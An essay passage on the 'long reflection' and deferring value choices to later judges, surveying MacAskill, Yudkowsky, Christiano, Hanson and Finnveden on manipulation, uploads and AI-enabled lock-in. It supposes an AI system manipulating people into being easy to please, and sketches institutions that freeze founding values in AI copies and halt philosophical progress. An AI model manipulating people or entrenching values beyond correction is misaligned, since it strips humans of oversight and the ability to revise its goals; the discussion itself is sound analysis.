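Until the judges are ready, the system needs a provisional definition of safety. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) offers a starting point. A viatopia is a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is one form it could take. The philosopher John Rawls identified goods that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests similar goods for a whole society, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

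A system could measure most of these using ordinary facts, but the last one refers to catastrophe, the term that deferral was supposed to leave open. Someone has to supply a provisional list of catastrophes, and it will reflect the writer's ontology. The benefactor would have put mass damnation at the top. His trustees might then have silenced heretics to protect society, even though heretics were the people most likely to correct him.

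A short list is therefore safer than a long one. It could contain only what people need to keep judging, such as food, life, and the freedom to disagree and investigate. Even this short list excludes beings that can suffer but can't take part in a debate.

### Who may judge?

The chain of delegates has the same weakness as Parfit's psychological continuity. Everyone in the chain can approve of the next person, yet the first can still find the last one repellent. In that case, it isn't clear whether the last delegate speaks for the first. The believer who expected to lose her faith denied that her later self would speak for her.

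Uploading makes the choice of judges even harder. If people believed before uploading that they would survive, their copies will say they survived, whether or not the copies feel anything. A panel of uploads might therefore conclude that uploading is safe even if it killed everyone. But restricting the panel to biological humans would unfairly exclude the copies if they are people.

Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let their combined volition decide whether to include chimpanzees. He rejects extrapolating each individual separately, because that would treat a six-month-old's mind as complete. That mind may contain no wish to grow into a human adult, so a literal extrapolation could turn the infant into some other kind of being. He also points out that humanity could move from a collective process to an individual one but not back. He admits that the programmers' choices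 will still make a huge difference, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

He considers a safeguard called the "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, he says, even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. So a judge's horror at an outcome is poor evidence that something has gone wrong.

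### Manipulation that nobody notices

People in the chain can check that tomorrow's delegate is fed and uninjured, but they can't always tell whether somebody has distorted that delegate's judgement. Christiano and colleagues imagine a virus that slowly changes a person's values with few visible effects. Each day would look normal, so nobody in the chain would have a reason to choose a different delegate. Small honest mistakes could add up in the same way. They accept this risk as unavoidable, since people already depend on each day's choices to make them into someone sensible tomorrow. That is true, but in ordinary life one person's bad judgement doesn't usually direct a powerful AI system.

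The system could have its own reason to manipulate people, since making them easy to please might be simpler than earning resources for them in a competitive economy. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having people from one possible future evaluate a different one, so that the system would gain nothing by changing the people in the future being evaluated.

They rely on the same comparison with other possible futures to deal with other manipulators as they applied to the paperclip advertisement. The system would have to consider what an adversary might have done, as well as its own options. They don't know whether it could answer such questions.

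This comparison could also count against genuine discoveries. Suppose a scientist who believes in souls runs an unusual experiment in one of a thousand possible futures, and it convinces her that souls don't exist. In the other 999, she still believes in them. Her conclusion is then as rare as the paperclip enthusiast's. The system could predict whether the other 999 versions of her would accept the evidence if they saw it. Most real discoveries would pass this test, but so would any manipulation that took the form of a persuasive argument.

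### When later is too late

Lukas Gloor, whose objection MichaelA reproduces, argues that deferral helps most if thoughtful and compassionate people control the future, but they would probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. He thinks most of the danger comes from futures that pass a point of no return without such people ever gaining control. He grants that keeping options open has some value, but not enough to justify leaving those dangers to our descendants.

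The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could keep the options open. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him as saying that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* reports a related criticism. To eliminate nearly all existential risk, humanity would have to make irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions it was supposed to postpone until after the reflection.

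One reply in a discussion of Hanson's article is that launching a superintelligence with humanity's values in 2025 could itself be an existential risk, judged by the values people would later hold. If it is worth spending millennia to reduce existential risk by a couple of percentage points, as Bostrom has argued, it may be worth waiting that long to get the values right. This is a strong argument for wanting a delay, but it doesn't answer Hanson's doubt that anyone could arrange one.

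Advanced AI could close the question much sooner. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They don't say this is likely, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system chosen values reliably.

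A dominant government could store its founding values in an AI system and keep copies in many places, with error correction to prevent even tiny changes. Other AI systems would run the army and the police. If those systems seemed to be drifting from the original values, the government could restart an unaltered copy and ask for its judgement. It could also ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote.

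Such an institution would still encounter new theories. Suppose the benefactor had been able to leave his fortune to one that would try to save souls. A restarted copy that learned there were no souls might begin to doubt the goal. The institution could redesign its AI systems to behave as the founder intended, or prevent them from seeing the evidence. Finnveden and his co-authors mention the extreme option of halting progress in philosophy, and even in technology, so that no situation arises where it is unclear how the original values apply. The institution could then go on trying to save souls for a million years without an ontological crisis, but only because it had made sure that nobody could correct its ontology.

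MacAskill describes several other routes to the same result in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If Stalin had been able to upload himself, he could have staffed the army and the Politburo with copies. Later rulers might design citizens who approve of them, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People could also lock in their own beliefs. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. If that guess is right, much could be settled before a long reflection has properly begun.

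Some lock-ins might not count as existential catastrophes. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can affect the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become fixed, as well as by reducing existential risk. A lock-in that removed 60% of the future's expected value would fall short of the 90% threshold that Greaves suggests, though it would pass her alternative of 50%. A system that acted only on events above the 90% threshold would let this lock-in happen, and the later judges might never get the power to object.

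One could try to lock in the practice of deferring to later judges, and Finnveden and his co-authors include democratic decision-making among the values that an AI system could preserve. A constitution might protect debate and leave everything else open. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that holding off change and limiting competition between values would require a strong central power. The constitution would also have to specify who can vote. If people could copy themselves, a faction could win an election by making a million copies of its leader. The drafters would have to decide in advance whether those copies counted as one voter or a million, because they couldn't put that question to a vote without first deciding whose votes to count.
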